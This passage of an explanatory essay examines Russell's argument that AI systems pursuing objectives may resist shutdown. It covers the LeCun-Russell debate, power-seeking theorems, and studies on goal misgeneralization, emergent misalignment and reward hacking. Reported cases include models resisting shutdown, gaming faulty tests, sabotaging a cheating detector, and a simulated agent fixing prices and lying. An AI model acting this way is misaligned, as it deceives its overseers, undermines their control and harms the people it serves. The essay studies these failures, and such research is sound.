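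By 2020 Pinker no longer asked who would program such a thing. He described the subgoal argument correctly, except for the words "at all costs", and tried to answer it.

### The argument on Facebook

AI researchers had the same dispute in public in September 2019. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had written *Don't Fear the Terminator* for *Scientific American*'s blog network. Like Pinker, they held that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and added that AI never needed to evolve a survival instinct. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion that followed.

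Russell responded with a small mathematical model of the coffee errand. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy is always to press the button. Russell stressed that the robot had no hatred and no survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

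Zador objected that Russell had assumed that attacking the human was the best solution, when in reality people might retaliate. In the earlier example, the robot gains one point by preventing a shutdown. If attacking its owner carried even a 5 percent risk of losing the coffee, the robot would do better to leave him alone. Zador compared the killer robot to someone who solves *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural or likely answer. He added that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch without killing anyone.

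Russell answered that the policy was the best one in the model as he had defined it. This is true, but it doesn't show how often real situations resemble the model. His better answer was that he also wants to avoid a robot that stops everyone from ever switching it off, even if it hurts nobody. Zador had made murder look unlikely by suggesting a more peaceful alternative, but people would still lose control of the machine.

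LeCun's strongest reply was that designers can simply put a safeguard in the objective. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If the objective subtracts two points for disabling the owner, the robot won't do it to gain one point. A much larger penalty would deter it even when a shutdown was likely.

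But a penalty for disabling the owner doesn't cover a robot that locks the kitchen door behind it or hides the remote control. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such exceptions to add each one to the objective. A designer could try to penalize anything that makes shutdown less likely, but an owner is also less likely to switch off a robot that does its job well. The safeguard would have to distinguish good service from evasion, which is Russell's original difficulty of writing a complete objective.

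LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is correct for a single errand, but not for an assistant with a continuing job. He wanted people to be able to add terms to the objective whenever a machine misbehaved. He thought this would be easier than correcting people or companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. They can do so only if the machine doesn't prevent the change, and Omohundro had given a reason why it might try to.

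LeCun proposed building a second machine, designed only to stop the first, in case all this failed. He expected the second machine to win every time if both had similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, inferred from Russell's remarks that the second machine would be armed and might also have the wrong objective.

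LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals drive behavior much more weakly than built-in goals, and cited orangutans, which are intelligent but don't seek to dominate. He may be right about animals, but in the coffee example the strength of the subgoal depends on how likely a shutdown is. Preventing a shutdown is worth one point when its chance is 1 percent and fifty points when its chance is 50 percent.

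LeCun's more serious objection was about the technology of the day. He said the debate was as idle as "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an intelligent, autonomous machine. Russell replied that people can see that an objective would be a problem without knowing how a future machine will pursue it more successfully. LeCun answered that essentially no existing AI system was autonomous, because people trained a system in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. Such a system doesn't work out that being switched off would lower its score. His description fitted most AI in 2019, but it fits less well now that companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

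The published thread also differs from Russell's account in the podcast, in which LeCun himself called click-through the incorrect objective. In the thread, LeCun cites Facebook's decision to drop click-through as an example of how companies fix mistakes, and Russell gives the reason: "Because it was the wrong objective function." LeCun's admission was less direct than Russell remembered, but Russell's point about Facebook doesn't depend on who said it.

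Bengio thought the dispute was about whether people could give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. This was a fair summary, since neither side had denied that a machine with a badly chosen objective could have a reason to protect itself. They disagreed about how easily designers could remove that reason.

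### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner was trying to prove a version of the instrumental convergence thesis when the thread appeared. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, written under the name TurnTrout, he called the debate "really, really confused". He thought the participants should have asked how likely seeking power is to be the best policy, given what people believe about the machine's objective and environment.

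*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019, published in 2021) took up that question. It cites the podcast among its sources for the possibility that fears of power-seeking come from anthropomorphism. Its theorems use a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which a machine moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function scores each state.

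Suppose a machine can either let someone switch it off for good or go to one of three rooms and stay there. Its reward function gives these four endings the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Being switched off gets the top score in six of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, or three-quarters, the best policy is to avoid shutdown. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99 percent. Because being off is only one of many possible endings, a reward function is unlikely to favor it unless someone designed it to.

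Turner and colleagues define power similarly, as how well a machine could do from a given state on average across many possible reward functions. If each state's score is a random number between 0 and 1, a machine stuck in one state can expect 1/2, while one that can choose the better of two states can expect 2/3. They prove that if one choice offers a copy of every option another offers, plus more, it tends to give the machine more power and to be the best choice. "Tends" here means that if we shuffle any reward function's scores among the states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favor the choice with more options as favor the other. A related theorem implies that, for a machine that maximizes its average reward in the long run, most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, although few of them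 resemble the game's own score.

These results give Russell a precise version of his claim that self-protection needs no instinct. But they assume a finite number of states, a machine that can see exactly which state it is in, and an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks and trained systems seldom meet these conditions, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They conjecture but don't prove that optimal machines will accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also note that designers don't choose reward functions at random and usually try to specify good ones.

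The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the theorems establish too little about catastrophe, because a machine that avoids being switched off need not try to take control from everybody. He also distinguishes what would help an agent achieve a goal from what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

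Thorstad also objects that the same counting can be made to favor shutdown. He imagines engineers replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. In the example with three rooms, a Dreamland of 97 states would contain the top-scoring ending in 97 percent of the shuffles, so most reward functions would now favor what is effectively a shutdown. If that reasoning is sound, engineers can easily remedy the danger. But if it fails because any sensible machine would treat the 97 states as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what machines will do.

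The Dreamland objection is convincing against treating the theorems as forecasts, but it doesn't refute the example of the coffee robot. That robot has a particular objective, and we can work out, without counting other reward functions, that a shutdown would lower its expected score. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between Turner's and Thorstad's. It finds an important truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, and states that truth precisely. But in many situations none of a machine's options clearly gives it more power than the others, and then the idea doesn't help predict what the machine will do.

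Another theorem, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is about the off switch. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains that under Thornley's assumptions, a machine that prefers what will happen if it stays on will try to prevent people from pressing the switch, and one that prefers what will happen if it is off will try to get the switch pressed. An important assumption is that the machine cares only about the results of tampering with the switch, not about the tampering itself. LeCun's safeguard would make the machine care about the tampering, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. However, Thorstad warns that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can make machines considerably less useful.

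Turner has since added a warning to his review. He now thinks it is a misconception that a reward function specifies a trained system's goals. Rewards change the system during training, and the system may come to pursue something else. If he is right, his theorems describe the best policy for a reward function, but not what a system trained on that function will try to do.

### Models that interfered with shutdown

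Thorstad describes a 2025 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether thirteen AI models would interfere with being shut down while working through a set of problems. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, did so between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Pinker had said that nobody would buy a device that fought its owner, but people were already using all three models, presumably without ever seeing them resist shutdown.

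A rival explanation is that the models had received conflicting instructions. They had a task to finish, and Thorstad notes that they had no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. A model that carried on may have been trying to obey the instruction to finish. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when they made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the work, but fell to 2 percent when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

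A team at Google DeepMind then found that still clearer instructions eliminated the behavior in three leading models. Resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them out and replace them with a more capable system. This is strong evidence against a survival instinct, because a model that valued its own existence should have resisted more on hearing this.

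It is weaker evidence against Russell. The coffee robot also resists because it has a task and its objective gives no weight to its owner's wish to stop it. But no instruction could change the robot's fixed objective, whereas a few plain sentences changed what these models did. LeCun was right in this case that a simple safeguard would work, though someone first had to find out which sentences were needed.

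Thorstad gives further reasons for caution in his 2026 paper: the tests involved a single task, the resistance did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that persisted after the first instructions came from one model. He accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless people intervene, but he doesn't think the tests tell us much about whether systems would resist when the result would be a catastrophe.

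The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton drew a bolder conclusion from a different test, in which a chatbot learned that a company planned to shut it down. He said of such systems, "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) points out that the chatbot had been instructed to pursue its assigned goal at all costs because nothing else mattered. When the writer asked Hinton whether the model had a survival instinct, he answered with the subgoal argument, that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realize it needs to survive. That argument is better than his original remark, but it gives machines a different reason for wanting to survive than ours.

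## Whether the argument fits systems trained on human text

Russell's coffee robot has a goal because somebody wrote it into the machine. Developers of language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, instead write a series of training objectives, and the finished model does whatever its training has made it likely to do. Russell's first premise, that people build AI systems to optimize fixed objectives, is true of how companies train these models but less clearly true of the models themselves.

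### How developers make a language model

In a 2023 interview with CNN, Russell compared a language model to a chain-link fence that covers 500 square miles and has about a trillion adjustable links. He said developers run 20 or 30 trillion words of text through it and adjust the links until it is good at predicting the next word, "and then you hope for the best."

This first stage, called pre-training, has an exact objective. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if *p* was 0.5 and 0.11 if *p* was 0.9. Training adjusts the links to lower the average penalty. The text is already fixed, so training doesn't reward making the world's writing easier to predict, though a machine that had this objective as its own goal might try to do that.

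Developers don't want predictions for their own sake. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, explains that accurate prediction requires many other abilities. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model has to be able to multiply. In another case, the text might be a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue it, the model has to keep track of what both of them want. Arithmetic and motives aren't part of the training objective, but the model learns about both because they help it predict.

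Next, developers turn this predictor into an assistant. They present text as a conversation and use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People's ratings usually train a second network to score answers, and those scores serve as rewards for the first. The model is now trained to raise its scores, but nobody has written down what the scores stand for. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that such rewards often mix what people want with what they believe will help them get it. For instance, if raters favor long answers because length usually goes with care, the model may learn to be long-winded.

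Developers also give models programming and mathematics problems and reward them when an automatic check accepts the answer. This stage is closest to Russell's standard model because "pass the tests" is a fixed objective. It also gives a model the most obvious reason for the kind of cheating METR found in o3.

| Stage | What people specify | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | An exact penalty for poor predictions | What the model should do with its abilities |
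| Training on ratings | Which answers people prefer | Why they prefer them |
| Training on tasks | An exact test of success | Whatever the test doesn't check |
| Use | An instruction in ordinary words | How to weigh it against other concerns |

A finished model normally receives no reward when someone uses it. The user may state an objective, but whether the model pursues it, and how literally, depends on what the model learned during training.

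### The right objective and the wrong goal

Russell places the mistake in the objective. Other AI safety researchers worry that developers could state the objective correctly and still get a machine that pursues something else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this failure as a case where a system in a new setting is still able to achieve the intended goal, but its behavior fits a different goal that had matched the intended one during training.

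Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated it with a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Nothing else earns points, so the objective was exactly what the researchers wanted. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, so training gave the agent no reason to distinguish getting the coin from going right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skillfully as before.

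Putting the coin in a random place in only 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the result, which supports Pinker's confidence in ordinary engineering. But the researchers already knew which two goals the agent might confuse. With a language model, there are far more possible confusions, and they are harder to guess.

In another of their games, the agent used keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it could use only half of them. It had learned to pursue keys as an end rather than just a means of opening chests. A machine might conceivably come to value staying switched on in the same way, and would then protect itself even when this no longer helped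 with its task.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* discusses the same failure and notes that better planning can make it worse, because the system pursues the wrong goal more competently. Russell's argument reaches the same conclusion but starts from a misspecified objective, which this failure does not require.

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to people. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, but people tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. Pinker, for example, wrote in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that he was childless by choice and that if his genes didn't like it, "they can go jump in the lake". He evidently doesn't want what evolution selected for, which is hard to square with his later assurance that a machine "wants what we tell it to want".

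### What reward does to a system

Alex Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking concern machines that maximize a reward function, came to doubt that training produces such machines. In his July 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward shapes a system without becoming its aim. Suppose someone trains a robot to put trash in a can by pressing a reward button each time it does. Each press strengthens the processes that led to the reward, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later discovers the button, Turner sees no general reason why it would seize the button, because its training has reinforced decisions about trash, and a robot that rewarded itself for pressing buttons would soon stop collecting trash.

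One objection is that training selects for whatever gets the most reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the only red object in a game is the goal, training favors an agent that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward. He concludes that researchers should stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximize and instead study what kind of thinking their training produces. If he is right, Russell and Pinker spent much of their podcast on the wrong question when they argued about whether people could write a good enough objective.

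*When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection to Turner's argument from the writer gwern, that many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. An obvious candidate is a program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest. Turner limited his essay to methods that adjust behavior directly, without such planning, and said he had not analyzed training that starts from a language model. This gap is important because a language model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before it receives its first reward, so further training can strengthen any tendency to think about them. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues, in which versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences, suggest that something like this can happen, although pleasing a grader is different from tampering with the reward itself.

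### What remains of King Midas

In the Midas story, a man gets exactly what he asked for. The story doesn't cover cases like the CoinRun agent, which was trained on the right objective but learned to pursue a different one.

People still make Midas's mistake with language models. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was told to run a business and maximize its profits. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The instruction did not mention honesty or competition law, and the model sacrificed both for profit, although it surely knew about them.

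Russell was still using the comparison in October 2026. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his interview with the technology publication The Information, says he thought the standard model had worked well in laboratories. A robot there might only be able to go to the elevator or greet a visitor, so people could foresee most of what it would do. He also regretted introducing the phrase "value alignment" in 2014, because people had concluded that the only solution was a machine that knew exactly what they wanted, which he considered unattainable.

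The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* opens with Russell's remark that OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was "about time". King Midas is a good comparison only if that model's reported deceptiveness came from a badly chosen reward, and it could instead have come from a goal that the model learned despite a good reward.

Russell's claim about competence still holds, since a capable machine with the wrong goal is dangerous however it acquired the goal. But correcting the objective may no longer be enough, which is also a problem for Russell's remedy. In the off-switch game, the robot defers to its owner because it aims to maximize her payoff, but somebody has to give it that aim. If training an agent to get coins can produce one that runs to the right, then training an assistant to help people could produce one that tries to look helpful. Pinker's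 engineers would face the same difficulty in giving a system their sensible list of goals.

### Hostility that nobody asked for

Russell's argument was meant to work even if machines never spontaneously became evil, which he had called vanishingly unlikely. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported something close to that. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw the user hadn't asked for or been warned about. None of the examples contained anything about harming people. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or dangerous answers about 20 percent of the time, including some in favor of enslaving humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

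Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Training on these examples didn't make the model hostile, even though the code was the same. The effect evidently depended on what the answers implied about the assistant giving them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on wrong advice about health, law and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Further training on only about 120 examples of secure code reversed the effect in a model trained on insecure code, reducing its misaligned answers to 0.1 percent.

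In these experiments, researchers supplied the bad examples on purpose. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study closer to how the problem could arise by accident. They taught a pre-trained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it for passing tests in some of the company's real training tasks, which they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on a program to detect this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

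After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It cheated as much as before, but most of its other misconduct disappeared.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found milder effects. They trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, and it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it gave no malicious answers on their main test. The two studies used different models and training, so neither shows how often this happens in general. But both show that a narrow flaw in the rewards can affect behavior well outside the task. Russell's argument explains why a model rewarded for passing tests would cheat on them, but it doesn't explain why the model would then help criminals.

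### Cheating that spreads between agents

In the studies discussed so far, models learned misconduct during training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using models that were already trained and changing only what they could see. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

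In most of the experiments, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted, usually labeled as accepted or rejected. These are some of the results for the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
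| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The second row fits Russell's argument quite well. The statement about acceptance was in effect an objective, and many agents followed it instead of the rule against cheating. The rest of the table is harder to explain by a fixed objective, because the same model, with the same rule, behaved differently depending on the agents around it. Vaid suggests that labeling a cheat as accepted acts as permission, and that the cheat also shows agents a method that works. Agents that copied a rejected cheat had the method without the permission, so both explanations are probably partly right.

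The habit of cheating carried over to some extent. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. But the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, with one agent planted in each to cheat in every round. Among the others, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread on the first problem. After three more rounds, 12 percent of agents were cheating when there were warnings and 30 percent when there were none. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

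This behavior resembles people cutting corners because their colleagues do, and it doesn't require malice. It isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, so the rates may not apply to other work. But the result weakens Pinker's advice to test a system thoroughly before using it, because a model that behaves well on its own may behave badly in a team.

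### Characters from human text

The leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that models adopt characters learned from human writing. Marks and colleagues call their version the *persona selection model*. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters because it has to predict what they would write. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Each new example is evidence about the assistant's character. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious than someone who writes them for a class, so only the first set of examples makes the assistant hostile. The same reasoning explains why permission to cheat made Anthropic's model better behaved. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns acting rather than bullying from playing a bully in a school play.

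Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, which they named the "toxic persona", that is strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the relevant patterns can be extracted before any harmful training.

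In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated such patterns in four smaller models. The results included many stories and descriptions of villains, domination and manipulation. When the researchers strengthened one pattern in a Google model, it wrote, "One world, one people, all worshipping me".

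Some of the characters come from the literature on AI risk. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which someone wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning as a warning to itself not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the model was presumably completing a familiar story about AI that the opening words strongly suggested.

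This account is persuasive but incomplete. The models that Vetter and colleagues trained on the web documents themselves didn't reliably become hostile. Models trained on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did become hostile, but at most about 10 percent of the time. Training on text about villains is therefore not enough to make a model reliably hostile, and the researchers couldn't show that these documents had created the patterns in the first place.

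Some of the measurements are also unreliable. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had AI judges score the same answers in different ways and got misalignment rates between 3.7 and 12.9 percent. They also trained a model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and found that 5.9 percent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Part of the effect may therefore come from disrupting a model with unusual data, whether or not the data suggests a malicious character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, which makes it harder to say what sort of character the model has adopted.

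Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a model's behavior its character explains. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman levels with no human examples, so training on rewards can teach a system to pursue a goal skillfully without any character to imitate. As companies train more on rewards, models may depend less on the people depicted in their training text and become more like the machine in Russell's original argument.

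### Human goals by imitation

Russell changed his account after ChatGPT appeared. He told CNN in 2023 that nobody knew whether language models had internal goals. But the people who wrote the training text had purposes, he said, so the natural result of imitating them was "an entity with similar kinds of goals". Training a machine to imitate people therefore blurs his earlier distinction between learning what someone wants and coming to want it too.

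By November 2026 Russell had applied this to survival. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026) reports a talk in New Delhi in which he said that a survival instinct would give AI systems a reason to act pre-emptively against people if they faced a general threat. The coffee robot protects itself only so that it can fetch the coffee, but an imitated instinct could persist after the task was finished.

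The shutdown tests give this little support so far, since the models in one study stopped resisting even when they learned that the shutdown would wipe them out. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, also dispute the larger worry. They explain why they think six arguments that a very advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause extinction all fail. The claim in their title applies better to pure imitation than to the models that companies sell, which are also trained heavily on rewards. Still, the paper suggests that human-like goals alone aren't enough for a catastrophe. Nearly everyone wants to survive, but few people attack others in advance to make sure they do.

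Russell's new view gives a reason to revisit Pinker's 2014 charge of projection. Pinker was right that intelligence doesn't bring an alpha-male psychology with it. But he assumed that a machine would lack human motives unless somebody designed them in, and developers have since put them in unintentionally by training machines on human writing.

Pinker can fairly reply that human writing also contains plenty of kindness, and that developers usually get the helpful assistant they want. He can even argue that pessimistic writing about AI causes part of the problem. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and others in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. A 2026 Quanta Magazine article on frightening stories about AI concluded that they reveal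 more about us than about language models, but that distinction is harder to draw when the models learn from those stories.

### Whether machines want anything

A skeptic may object that Russell's vocabulary is anthropomorphic, because a machine that follows mathematical rules has no "objectives" and doesn't "want" anything. This objection is easy to answer for the training objective, since −ln *p* is a formula that someone wrote down, but harder to answer for a learned goal, which nobody can look up.

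The usual reply is that words like "want" only have to help us predict behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we treat a chess program as wanting to win because this is the best way to anticipate its moves, whatever is happening inside it. A mechanic, by contrast, learns no more from hearing that a car doesn't want to start than from hearing that it won't start.

Langosco and colleagues turn this idea into a test by comparing how well a system's behavior fits the assumption that it is pursuing some goal with how well it fits the assumption that it isn't. As a simplified example, suppose an agent makes ten moves, all to the right. If each move has a probability of 0.9 assuming the agent is trying to reach the right-hand end, and 0.5 assuming it moves at random, the whole sequence is about 350 times more likely under the first assumption. The test does not depend on whether the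 system has consciousness or feelings, which Russell has always said are irrelevant to the risk.

The test can't always show which goal a system has. The CoinRun agent could have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level or simply going right, and the researchers needed further experiments to favor the second explanation. Gupta and colleagues warn that the same behavior in a language model might come from a real internal goal, role-play, ambiguous instructions or a habit of finishing tasks. These explanations predict different behavior in new situations, so the choice of words matters. Gupta and colleagues want stronger evidence when researchers use human terms to support claims about safety, though they don't reject those terms.

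Marks and colleagues recommend thinking about assistants in human terms. They think it makes sense to attribute wants to the assistant as a character, as readers do with Hamlet, but they are warier of attributing wants to the network that produces the character. Pinker has little reason to object to attributing goals to AI in general, since he has cited AI as proof that purpose doesn't require a soul. He objects to attributing particular motives, and experiments can test for those.

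### People with bad objectives

Russell's argument is about well-meaning people who state their wishes badly, and it leaves out people who want to do harm and state their wishes well. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, an opinion article in VentureBeat, Franzen (2026) worries less about AI killing all of humanity than about some people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. A machine that does exactly what such a user intends is more dangerous than one that misunderstands him.

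The two problems can overlap. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could put harmful examples into a model's training data, and emergent misalignment suggests that the examples needn't mention what the attacker wants. A few thousand pieces of flawed code might be enough to make the model hostile in other ways.

Russell accepts that misuse is a separate problem. He told CNN that even if researchers learned to build perfectly safe AI, they would still have to stop "Dr. Evil" from building another kind. He thought laws alone wouldn't be enough, since laws against malicious software haven't eliminated it. Computers now run any program they don't recognize as dangerous. He wants hardware and operating systems to run only programs verified as safe, which he called a big change in the whole global digital ecosystem. It would also require a definition of "safe" that a computer could check,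 and nobody yet has one for a language model.

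## Whether the argument has persuaded skeptics

Russell expected people to take the danger of a badly stated objective more seriously than the danger of an evil robot. AI researchers may especially need an explanation of AI risk that doesn't involve evil robots. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, suspects that many of them have "Terminator-aversion" because sensational press coverage has led them to associate every mention of AI risk with Hollywood.

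The argument has largely failed to persuade its best-known skeptics. Pinker accepted much of it but still thought the worry misplaced, LeCun and Zador replied that designers could add safeguards, and Mitchell denied that goals can be neatly separated from intelligence. But all four had already taken public positions, so they may be harder to persuade than the average researcher.

### The question put to AI researchers

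AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish in leading AI venues about the argument. Respondents read a summary of Russell's 2014 reply to Lanier. The summary covers his points about high-quality decisions, human values and omitted variables, and his claim that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources for its task. It ends with a reference to King Midas and the line "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." AI Impacts then asked, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?"

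The results appear in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The first two surveys covered authors from two machine learning conferences, and the third covered six venues.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
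| Respondents to the whole survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Moderately important, unimportant or not real | 61% | 42% | 46% |
| Harder or much harder than other AI problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

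The 2017 paper gives the second-highest answer as "an important problem", without the "very" that appears in the 2022 version. If the survey's wording really changed, respondents in 2022 were agreeing to a stronger statement, so the rise since 2016 was larger than it looks. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, still described the results of a fourth survey, from 2024, as "coming soon".

These figures are good evidence that AI researchers don't regard the argument as science fiction. In 2022 only 4 percent said it didn't point at a real problem, down from 11 percent in 2016. The 2023 survey also suggests that they distinguish the argument from other concerns they hear about AI. About 55 percent of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 54 percent of those who read Russell's argument called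 the problem very important or among the most important in the field.

It is harder to say that Russell's wording made the difference, because nobody in these surveys read a rival version, such as one about killer robots or paperclips. AI Impacts also named Russell in the question, and some respondents may have deferred to him because they had studied from his textbook. Nobody answered before reading the summary, so the surveys can't show how many respondents started out as skeptics.

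### Important but not existential

The summary does not mention extinction. Its strongest warning is that a machine's solution "may be highly undesirable". It omits Russell's next sentence, which warns that a highly capable decision maker could have an irreversible impact on humanity. Pinker could have answered "moderately important" without changing his mind.

The last row of the table shows that support for Russell's argument has little to do with how likely respondents think an extremely bad outcome is. Between 2016 and 2022, the share who gave one of the top two answers rose from 39 to 58 percent, but the median estimate of that chance stayed at 5 percent. From 2022 to 2023, the share of researchers who put the chance at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. Still, a median of 5 percent is far above the "infinitesimal" risk Pinker described, so the typical respondent disagreed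 with him too.

Opinion of the argument also did not follow expectations about how soon very capable machines would arrive. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' combined forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060, while support for the argument grew. In 2023 the forecast moved up to 2047, but the share who ranked the problem among the most important fell from 21 to 13 percent. Some of this may be noise, since AI Impacts puts most of its questions to random subsets of respondents.

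The summary also combines the King Midas problem with the claim that a machine will protect itself, and researchers may not accept the two equally. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers what some leading AI systems would be like in 2043, 82 percent thought it likely or very likely that the systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Respondents rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely of the eleven traits listed. They apparently found the first claim more believable, although the second does more to make the risk existential.

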